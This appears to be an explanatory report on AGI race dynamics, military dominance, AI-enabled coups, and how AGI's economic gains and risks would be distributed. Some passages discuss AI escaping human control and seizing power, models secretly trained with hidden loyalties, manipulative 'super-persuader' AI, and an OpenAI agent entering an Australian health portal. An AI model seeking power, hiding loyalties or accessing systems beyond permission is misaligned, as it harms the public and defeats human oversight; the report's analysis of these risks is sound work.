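William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two forecasters quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think that if nobody agrees to slow down, the world is likely to make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal pace. Suppose that AI development becomes ten times faster when a developer reaches AGI, stays that fast for a year, and then returns to its old pace, and that a competitor follows the same path four months later. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from AGI.

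| Months since the leader reached AGI | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 14 | 122 | 100 | 22 |
| 16 | 124 | 120 | 4 |

For eight months the leader is the equivalent of more than three years ahead, but by month 16 the gap is back to four months. Unless the rapid progress continued, the leader would have to disarm its competitor or stop its project during those eight months to dominate it permanently. If the burst lasted only three months, the gap would reach 31 months and start to close a month after the burst ended. If the follower stole the leader's model in month 8, the gap would fall from 40 months to zero.

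A single advance may not put a country far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that does not mean it could dominate one at level 29. Supporters of racing tend to assume that at some level a country can dominate everyone below it, however close behind they are.

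### How far behind the followers are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimates this gap using its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. The average gap is 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, but a change this small is weak evidence that the leaders are pulling away.

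The lag of open models varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, which require spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same ratio applied to Epoch's figure of four months, the lag would be nearly eight months. The post cautions that some of the difference may come from the outside companies that host open Chinese models, because a poor host can lower a model's score.

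A four-month lag also doesn't mean that the follower will catch up in four months. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models' scores on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already at 60, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag how long an open model would take to reach that score. Still, a follower can do valuable work without matching the leader. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

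None of these comparisons directly measures the gap between the United States and China, though several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They also leave out models that developers use internally but have not released. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have good reasons not to release its best model, so its lead might not show up in public tests.

Chips are harder to copy than models. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. A competitor with the same model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, so it would have far less AI labour for research and other work. Katzke and Futerman expect that only rich states with laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence, and think the United States and its allies are best placed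 to do it. But the American advantage depends partly on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and on export controls that Washington has repeatedly loosened.

A model is much easier to steal than a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, where level 5 would protect a developer from a top-priority attack by a powerful state. Experts generally put the AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the companies could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, without stealing its parameters. Either way, a competitor still needs chips and skilled people to run and improve the model.

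### From better models to military power

For a lead in AI models to become lasting dominance, it must also give the leader power over other governments. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Such technologies spread gradually through economies and across borders, so a country can remain competitive without being at the forefront. Military strength also depends on the manufacture of drones and other weapons in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

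Katzke and Futerman accept much of this argument for AGI, where a country might gain more by using the technology widely than by inventing it. They think superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, but only if it caused a sudden leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other countries could see it coming and build their own systems or attack the project. The history of electricity may be a poor guide to superintelligence, which, unlike electricity, might design factories and plan its own adoption. It would still need materials, machines and time.

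Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle to lasting dominance. China and Russia could retaliate against any country that tried to subdue them, so the leader in AGI would have to find and destroy their missiles and submarines beforehand or shoot down nearly everything they launched. If a country launched 100 warheads and the leader's defences had a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all would be about 0.6%. Even at 99% per warhead, it would be only about 37%. Katzke and Futerman observe that the risk of losing one major city is enough to deter the United States from a war it might ultimately win.

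The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to treat deterrence as certain, but it doesn't show that a way around it exists. A superintelligent adviser might also help its owner achieve its aims through persuasion or bargaining, which nuclear weapons do little to prevent.

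### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume that winning an AI race would bring dominance, and argue that this makes racing dangerous to the racer. They also assume that governments understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival. A government that believes its rival is about to gain complete power over it has reason to attack first. It might try to keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories.

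Katzke and Futerman see three ways the leader might avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it. The leader might keep the project secret, but it would have to hide huge data centres, their electricity use and the movements of its researchers. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

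Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the model have more reason to attack. Strict precautions against spies also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, where one strike could do more damage.

The leader might also lose control of the system. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. It would probably have developed very quickly, since slow progress would have given rivals time to respond. Its makers would therefore have had little chance to test their methods of controlling it, and competition would make them hurry even more.

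In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to make superintelligence safe. This makes sense if the lead is large and nobody interferes. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it with acceptable losses. He also assumes that the US government would want to use its lead for safety.

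Katzke and Futerman's case for mutual restraint rests on their trust dilemma. Their example gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.) A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should do the same when

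10q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/9.

An 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify holding back too. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be 50%, and if it were worth 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough. A government that is confident it can avoid a war and control its AI will place a high value on racing alone, so the argument is weakest for the governments that most need persuading.

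In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing while a rival holds back would bring dominance, so they lower its value from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. If both sides race, each gets 1, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a government does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival holds back. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, but the order is enough to favour racing. Their case against racing therefore depends on their other arguments, mainly that it provokes rivals to race and that governments have other ways to stop them.

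### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, divide the dangers of a race into being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of AI. States faced the first two in earlier arms races. The United States might start a race with China and be overtaken.

War could come from misjudgement as well as from fear of falling behind. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no reliable way to measure how much an AI system adds to a country's strength. Both sides might therefore expect to win, particularly if one had secretly disabled some of the other's forces through a cyberattack. A weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch its missiles, much as the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to automate launch decisions. A race would also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely.

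Rendall and his co-authors are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the work. The danger of war would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

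Unlike an ordinary arms race, a race to superintelligence could end with both states losing, because the AI might escape human control and become the dominant power itself. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The question was about how AI systems would behave, and a system that sought power might not get it. The risk of losing control also makes it less likely that any state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, since a state has to control the AI in order to use it.

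### Dominance at home

If a country wins the race, avoids war and keeps control of its AI, the people who command the system might have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. People who seize power have normally needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do these jobs could remove this check.

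"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could secretly train models to serve his own interests, and these loyalties might remain hidden after the army adopts the models. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks. The report's proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, inspecting models for hidden loyalties and giving several groups access to powerful capabilities.

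Katzke and Futerman think a race would make such safeguards harder to establish, because the work would be hurried and secret. Forethought warns that in a private project, the company's chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once he controlled AGI. The government could step in, but whoever ran its project would then have control.

A coup requires a smaller advantage than world domination does. A president could use AGI against his own citizens even if ten other countries had systems just as good, as long as the citizens did not. Spreading AGI among governments would therefore protect countries from one another, but might not protect people from their own rulers.

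### What would favour either view

Some of the disagreement could be settled by observation before anyone builds superintelligence.

| Question | Evidence for lasting dominance | Evidence that rivals could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up AI research? | Models improve much faster with the same computing power | AI does more of the work, but models improve no faster |
| Does the lead widen? | Each month of lag represents more and more progress | Followers match the leader's abilities soon enough to stay competitive |
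| Can rivals copy the leader? | Developers reach security level 5 and prevent distillation | Stolen or distilled models work about as well as the originals |
| Does AI bring military power? | Factories produce far more weapons within months, and submarines become easy to track | Armed forces take years to adopt AI, and submarines stay hidden |

So far, the short lags of open-weight models suggest that followers can catch up, but nobody has measured these lags during an intelligence explosion. A steady lag would not rule out such an explosion. In the example with the table of monthly progress, the follower reaches every stage exactly four months after the leader, yet for eight months it is 40 months' work behind.

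Military evidence would be the most important and the hardest for outsiders to obtain. A government that learned how to find every enemy submarine would keep the method secret. A rival that found out might attack before the rest of the world knew anything had changed.

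## Who would gain and who would bear the risk without new policy

AGI could leave some people much richer and others poorer even if nobody used it to dominate anyone. Markets, existing tax laws and the location of data centres would determine who received the income if there were no new policy, and far more people would bear the risks than would share in that income.

### From workers to owners

Suppose an insurance company has $100 million a year left after paying claims, of which $60 million goes to its staff and $40 million to its owners. An AI company offers to do half of the staff's work for $5 million. If the insurer accepts, the staff receive $30 million, the AI company $5 million and the owners $65 million. If other insurers do the same, competition will lower prices and pass some of the owners' gain to customers. People who lose their jobs can look for new ones, as they did after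 earlier inventions, but AGI could do most of the new jobs too.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, extend this to a whole economy. In their model, production needs physical capital (such as buildings, chips and robots) and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks require people, those tasks limit total output, and labour keeps a substantial share of income in the long run. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero.

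The makers of AI software may see their share of income rise sharply at first, but software is easy to copy, so chips and robots become the scarce input and nearly all income eventually goes to their owners. The companies that train the best AI models might therefore not make the largest profits in the long run, though a company with a monopoly could keep more than the economic model suggests.

Few people own much capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec et al. quote US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Nearly everyone can work, so a shift from wages to profits moves income from a widely held source to a narrowly held one.

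### Why wages might still rise

A smaller share of a much larger economy can still be a larger income. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would rise by two thirds.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines an economy in which AGI can do any job if it has enough computing power. Workers can't earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If $8 of computing can do an hour of an accountant's work, no client will pay the accountant much more than $8 for that hour. The wage stays above zero because chips doing accounts can't do other work at the same time.

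In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't exceed the human share of all the computation that people and machines can do. The limit is 50% when machines match people and about 1% when they do a hundred times as much. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and the world's computers about 10²¹. On the lower estimate for the brain, computing would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains, so labour's share might remain large for years after AGI arrived. But if AI could do people's jobs with far less computation than a brain uses, the share would fall much sooner.

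Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also shows that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI if computing and labour were the only scarce resources. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. Individual workers could still earn less, especially if AI suddenly became able to do the last task in which it had not competed with them. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AGI economy also needs, though Restrepo expects AGI to ease such shortages.

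Another model, in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), separates the effect on wages from the effect on labour's share of income. Both depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from labour to AI when AI becomes cheaper. Labour's share falls if the elasticity is above 1, but wages fall only if it is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary physical capital. If α is one third, the second threshold is 3, so at an elasticity between 1 and 3, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

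There is some historical evidence that automation raises wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and concludes that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries it covers. But automation in that period replaced only part of what people do, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of AI that replaces nearly all of it.

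Physical work may give workers more protection. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which machines can never do some essential physical task. Under its assumptions, if physical work accounts for 20% of the value of output, workers keep 20% of income however much computing the economy has. This protection would end once someone built a robot that could do the task.

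### From poorer countries to richer ones

Suppose a British bank pays a call centre in Nairobi $10 million a year, then replaces it with an American AI service that costs $3 million. The bank saves $7 million, the AI company takes in $3 million, and Kenya loses $10 million of export income, along with the taxes on it. These sums cancel out, so the world gains only what the Nairobi staff produce in their next jobs, less the cost of running the AI.

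Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how automation can make a country with little to sell except labour poorer, even if the world as a whole becomes richer. Many poor countries export goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make. If automation reduces the world's demand for labour, the price of these exports falls relative to the price of imports.

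In the simplest version of the model, world output per worker is k^α, where k is capital per worker and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α. A country that owns no capital receives only the wage, (1 − α)k^α. The table uses illustrative numbers, with k = 3 and α rising from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Per worker | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 1.55 | 1.73 | +12% |
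| Income of capital owners | 0.62 | 0.87 | +40% |
| Wage | 0.93 | 0.87 | −7% |

A country with average capital per worker would gain 12%, while one with only labour would lose 7%. With these numbers, any country with less than about 27% of the average capital per worker would be worse off.

The loss might be temporary, because higher returns encourage investment and more capital makes workers more productive. If investment continued until the return on capital fell back to its original level, the wage in the example would rise to 1.21, or 30% above where it started. However, the world would need nearly twice as much capital per worker, which could take decades to accumulate. Korinek and Stiglitz also show that workers can lose permanently if production depends on land or minerals, whose owners may then take all the gains. But AI that reduces the need for oil or metals would hurt the countries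 that export them.

Restrepo's result about total wages doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the world's workers as a group. A representative group of those workers could rebuild the old economy without AGI, but Kenya could not do so alone because it would have lost its foreign customers.

Within one country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no authority can do this across borders, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI models, distinguishes a "Compute North", whose governments have legal authority over advanced chips, from a "Compute South", which has to rent them. Governments in the Compute North can tax the developers and data centres. A government elsewhere can tax local companies that use AI, but has much less power to tax the profits of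 their foreign supplier. Growiec and his co-authors note that inequality within such a country is the same whether the proceeds go to foreigners or to an AI system that manages its own money.

Automation could also weaken governments' finances. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held in December 2025. Participants worked through two five-year scenarios, one with slow, uneven AI adoption and one with rapid adoption. In both, governments risked collecting less tax on wages while having to spend more on people who had lost their jobs. This would be especially difficult for a poor state that already struggles to collect taxes.

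### What the IMF projects for ordinary AI

The most detailed projections assume AI much less powerful than AGI. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI would raise productivity in different countries and puts the results into an IMF model of the world economy. The estimates depend on how many of a country's jobs AI affects, how well prepared its institutions and workforce are, and whether it can get the necessary chips and data.

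| Gain in GDP after ten years | Low-growth scenario | High-growth scenario |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.3% | Nearly 4% |
| United States | 1.9% | 5.6% |

Poor countries gain in these projections too, but advanced economies could gain about twice as much. If poorer countries had less access to AI, its effect on growth would be more than three times as large in the United States as in low-income countries. Better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it. One reason for the gap is that AI affects up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, where more people do farming and other manual work. Having fewer affected jobs protects some workers from being replaced but also limits the possible gains.

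The IMF model has no explicit unemployment and leaves out inequality within countries, so it can't show whether a Kenyan clerk would share in Kenya's gain. Its results also can't simply be scaled up for AGI, because a country might benefit from software that helps its clerks but lose from software that replaces them.

Countries that adopt AI late may be worse off before they benefit. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models economies that borrow on world markets. In the model, better-prepared countries adopt AI early and grow faster, while the others face rising borrowing costs. A government in Laos, for example, might have to pay more to borrow for a power station because investors preferred data centres in Japan. Che and colleagues expect the resulting gap to be temporary, though it could last a long time.

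### What would spread the gains

Much of AI's value may go to its users. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of running certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99%. If a nurse in rural Malawi would pay $5 for a second opinion and gets it for five cents, she gains $4.95. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and most of it appears in neither company profits nor GDP.

Open-weight models help keep prices low because any company with suitable chips can run them and compete for customers. As long as the best open models stay only a few months behind closed ones, a developer can't charge monopoly prices for long for abilities that open models will soon match. A country that uses open models also sends less money abroad in fees, though it may still have to rent chips.

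A poor country can benefit from AI without building a frontier model. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that adopting and adapting AI costs far less than building it. AI can also supply skills that are scarce in developing countries, and AI medical advice is worth more in a district without a doctor than in central London. The Bank warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. A developer could raise its prices or keep its best models for itself, and a government could restrict exports.

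Use of AI is growing quickly in poorer countries. *The Next Great Divergence*, a United Nations Development Programme report, found that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. That share is high partly because most of the world's people live there. In some rich countries two people in three use AI, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that two billion people have no internet access and that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day.

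Middle-income countries also differ greatly from one another. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concludes in its bulletin *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) that better digital infrastructure, skills and institutions could help these countries catch up in the long term. Wiaterek and Snoeij's *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) points to obstacles that better schools and networks alone would not remove: governments treat AI as a matter of national security and are reluctant to share it, and companies expect little profit and uncertain regulation in poor countries.

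### What has happened so far

The number of users has grown and prices have fallen, but the effects on wages and on the gap between countries are much less clear. Growiec and his co-authors call AI's economic impact disappointing so far outside narrow applications such as coding and telemarketing. They cite one study that links AI development to a lower labour share in European regions, which suggests that some income may already be shifting away from workers.

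*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, analyses data from 56 economies and 16 industries. It concludes that generative AI is likely to benefit advanced economies more in the short run, partly because they do more knowledge-intensive work. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries after a long period of narrowing.

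If investors expected AGI to bring explosive growth soon, they would probably demand higher interest rates now, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Barhoumi and colleagues find little sign of this in current rates. Investors can be wrong, and their expectations about growth do not show who would receive the income from it.

### Danger without consent

Most economic forecasts leave disasters out. Growiec and his co-authors do describe a future in which AI seizes all physical capital and decides how much people receive, possibly nothing. But they assume the world avoids this, because redistribution policy would otherwise be irrelevant.

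Harm from an accident or misuse can spread beyond the country that built the system. A criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third. If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, the infection would spread to people who have no connection to the developer.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal, a small example of people bearing risk from a system built abroad. Australia has no leading AI developer of its own, and the Australians who relied on the portal had no say in how OpenAI trained or supervised its agents. But Australia is a rich American ally with a market that OpenAI would not want to lose, so it would have far more influence after such an incident than Malawi would.

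People impose risks on strangers all the time. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and nobody could drive if they needed each pedestrian's permission. Most people accept this because the risk is small, the law makes drivers carry insurance, and pedestrians also benefit from roads and often drive too. The race to AGI has few of these features. A Malawian farmer does nothing that endangers OpenAI's staff to a comparable degree, and no insurer could cover a global catastrophe. Anyone who defends exposing the farmer to this risk has to show that he can also expect to gain from AGI.

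### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose AGI causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise works well. A party gains G if it works and loses L in a disaster. On average, that party is better off only if

(1 − p)G > pL, or G > pL/(1 − p).

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Gains and losses are in years of a party's present welfare, so L = 10 means that a disaster is as bad for the party as losing ten years at its present standard of living. If the probability of disaster is p = 5% and L = 10, the gain without a disaster has to exceed 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, for the party to benefit on average.

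| Party | Gain if AGI works | Average result at p = 5% | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | +4.25 | 33% |
| Bystander | 0.2 | −0.31 | 2% |

The developer should accept the risk and the bystander should refuse it. They agree about the probability of disaster and would suffer equally if it happened, so the developer can make a choice that harms the bystander without being reckless or badly informed. Their interests conflict at any risk between 2% and 33%. The last column comes from solving the inequality for p, which gives G/(G + L).

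If a disaster killed people with forty good years ahead of them, L would rise to 40 and the required gain to 2.1. The developer would still accept, but the bystander's gain would have to be more than ten times as large. Someone who also counted future generations would require an even larger gain.

In the original example, the developer could make the project worthwhile for the bystander by giving up some of its gain. Each bystander needs another 0.33 if AGI works. The developer can give up 4.47 before it reaches its own limit of 0.53, which is enough to compensate 13 bystanders. With 14 or more bystanders per developer, no division of the gains could make everyone better off on average. This assumes that each unit of welfare the developer gives up provides one unit for a bystander. In practice the developer could compensate more bystanders with money, because a dollar is worth more to a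 poor person than to a rich one.

### The cost of waiting

Refusing the risk also means that more people die if AGI would have cured fatal diseases. A patient with one year to live (L = 1), to whom AGI would give five more good years (G = 5), should accept any risk of disaster below 83%.

For most people, the better comparison is between building AGI now and building it later. Suppose a delay for safety research would reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. Before subtracting any loss from waiting, the bystander's average result would improve from −0.31 to about +0.10, and the developer's from 4.25 to 4.85. The bystander should favour the delay if the loss from waiting is less than 0.41, and the developer if it is less than 0.60. Even a selfish developer would therefore have reason to wait, provided no rival went ahead in the meantime. A delay that did not make AGI safer would only postpone the cures.

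A poor patient's reason to hurry also depends on whether the cure would reach her. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall that the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1650, a woman in labour could benefit from forceps only if she could hire a Chamberlen. Other doctors adopted them only after a Flemish surgeon demonstrated his own version in 1723.

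## Arguments for sharing the benefits, and the objections

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. Unlike the Chamberlens, Volvo shared its invention, letting other manufacturers use the patent free of charge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Most people admire Volvo's decision, but they may disagree about whether the company had a duty to make it. An AI company can refuse to share without wronging anyone if sharing is merely generous, but if other people have a claim on the benefits, keeping everything does them an injustice and gives governments a reason to step in. Supporters of sharing offer five main arguments, which differ on who should receive something and how much.

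### Compensation for risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that people who expose others to danger owe them something for it, and that whoever builds superintelligence exposes everyone alive to danger. The builders therefore owe the girl part of the gain if all goes well. The paper extends this argument into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider paying people for the risk itself. Such payment matters most when nobody could compensate the victim afterwards, for example because the victim was dead.

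One objection is that paying people for a risk doesn't mean they consented to it. If a factory stores explosives next to a village, it can't put this right by sending cheques to households that would have refused the deal. Another is that people receive their share of AGI's benefits only if there is no disaster, so someone else has risked their lives for a benefit they may never get.

People do accept some dangers for money, as oil rig workers do, so a large enough share might still make the risk worth taking. But if each of the world's 8.2 billion people wanted $100,000 to accept a 5% chance of death, the total would be $820 trillion, about seven times last year's world output. If the risk were 0.1% and the price fell in proportion, each person would want $2,000, and the total would be about $16 trillion, or 14% of world output. Developers could therefore pay in full only if AGI made the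 world vastly richer or if they first made the risk very small.

No payment would be enough for someone who cares above all about humanity's survival. The compensation argument works well for a cyberattack or an industrial accident, where victims survive and money can help them. When the possible harm is extinction, the argument's first premise is a better reason to reduce the danger than to compensate people for it.

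Getting permission from all eight billion people isn't feasible, since a single refusal would stop the project. Governments could agree on their citizens' behalf, but many don't represent their citizens. Bostrom and his co-authors add that an AI "super-persuader" might be able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own.

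They also warn that charging developers for every risk without crediting them for the good they do to strangers could discourage useful inventions. If the girl in Azerbaijan later receives a cheap cure for malaria, that partly compensates her for the risk.

In *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post on LessWrong, the writer Wei Dai is reported as objecting to Bostrom's plan for widely owned AGI companies. Dai argues that it would reward the companies' leaders and early investors for having increased existential risk, the danger of extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Bostrom replies that no tax on raising this risk exists today, and that it might be bad to punish people afterwards for following existing incentives. He would rather rely on praise and blame, though he also accepts higher taxes, as long as they aren't close to 100%. His reply is a reasonable argument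 against retroactive penalties, but it doesn't apply to a tax that governments announce now on models that haven't been trained yet.

### Diminishing returns

An extra $1,000 does far more good for a Malawian farmer than for a Californian engineer. If money does more good for people who have less of it, and if the income from AGI would otherwise go mostly to people who are already well off, then moving some of it to the poor increases the total good it does.

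Economists often describe the diminishing benefit of extra income with logarithmic utility, which measures welfare by the logarithm of income. Doubling anyone's income then adds the same amount of welfare (ln 2), whether they started with $1,000 or $100,000. A trillion dollars can double a year's income for a billion people who earn $1,000 or for ten million who earn $100,000. The first use adds a hundred times as much welfare because it gives the same benefit to a hundred times as many people.

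One objection is that much of the money might never reach the intended recipients. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes problems with two ways of distributing it. If companies pay people directly, outsiders decide how to allocate resources inside another country. If the money goes through local governments, politicians may interfere with it or hide where it went. The table shows how much these losses matter under logarithmic utility.

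| Use of $1 trillion | Gain per person | Good done, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million people on $100,000, all of it arrives | $100,000 | 1 |
| A billion people on $1,000, all of it arrives | $1,000 | 100 |
| The same billion, half arrives | $500 | 58 |
| The same billion, a tenth arrives | $100 | 14 |
| The same billion, 0.7% arrives | $7 | 1 |

More than 99% of the money could disappear before the richer group became the better choice. But the table leaves out any harm the lost money could do. If a dictator spends it on his secret police, the transfer may leave his people worse off.

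The hundredfold advantage also depends on the logarithm, which is a convenient assumption. In a more general formula, η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and the advantage in this example is 100 to the power of η. The logarithm corresponds to η = 1. The advantage is tenfold if η is 0.5 and ten-thousandfold if η is 2. It disappears only if η is 0, which means an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

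Sharing might also weaken the incentive to build AGI. If investors expect to give up much of the profit, they may build it later, and the poor would wait longer for the cheaper goods it would have brought them anyway. Suppose AGI is about to arrive and will be worth $200 a year to a poor worker without a sharing scheme and $400 with one. If the scheme delays AGI by two years, she receives $7,200 over the next twenty years instead of $4,000. The delay would have to exceed ten years to make her poorer over that period. With a smaller share or a worse scheme, a shorter delay would be enough.

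This reasoning seems to require utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good. Many philosophers reject that view because it demands too much and allows some people to be sacrificed for others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker premise, that if we can achieve something extraordinarily good while giving up little, we ought to do it. Critics reply that building advanced AI costs a great deal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible gain to the world, though they concede that some philosophers count only the absolute burden on the giver.

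### Common contribution

AI companies train their models on text that millions of people wrote, and they rely on mathematics and computer science that universities developed largely with public money. If people who contribute to a joint product deserve a fair return, and nearly everyone has contributed to AI, then nearly everyone deserves a return from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call these shared contributions the "global tree of knowledge". They include both the discoveries of earlier generations and what people contribute now, even teachers, miners and taxpayers with no direct connection to AI.

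The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't usually owe anything for public benefits they receive passively. If a neighbour plays music I enjoy, he can't send me a bill. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers actively collect human knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into something they sell.

It is harder to explain why this should apply to AI in particular. The inventors of the washing machine also relied on centuries of physics, and nobody pays the world a share of the profits from washing machines. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly accept the comparison, since they mean their argument to cover every technology that could transform life for the better. One difference is that AI developers use the writing itself as an input, and the finished model can compete with the writers.

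The argument from common effort also doesn't establish how large each person's share should be. Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year and owes half of it to the people who wrote its training text, which runs to ten trillion words. A novelist who contributed 100,000 words would receive $500 a year, and a Malawian farmer who has never published anything would receive nothing. If the company instead divided the $50 billion equally among everyone alive, each person would get about $6. Payment by contribution would favour rich countries, whose people have written much of the text on the internet, and could widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

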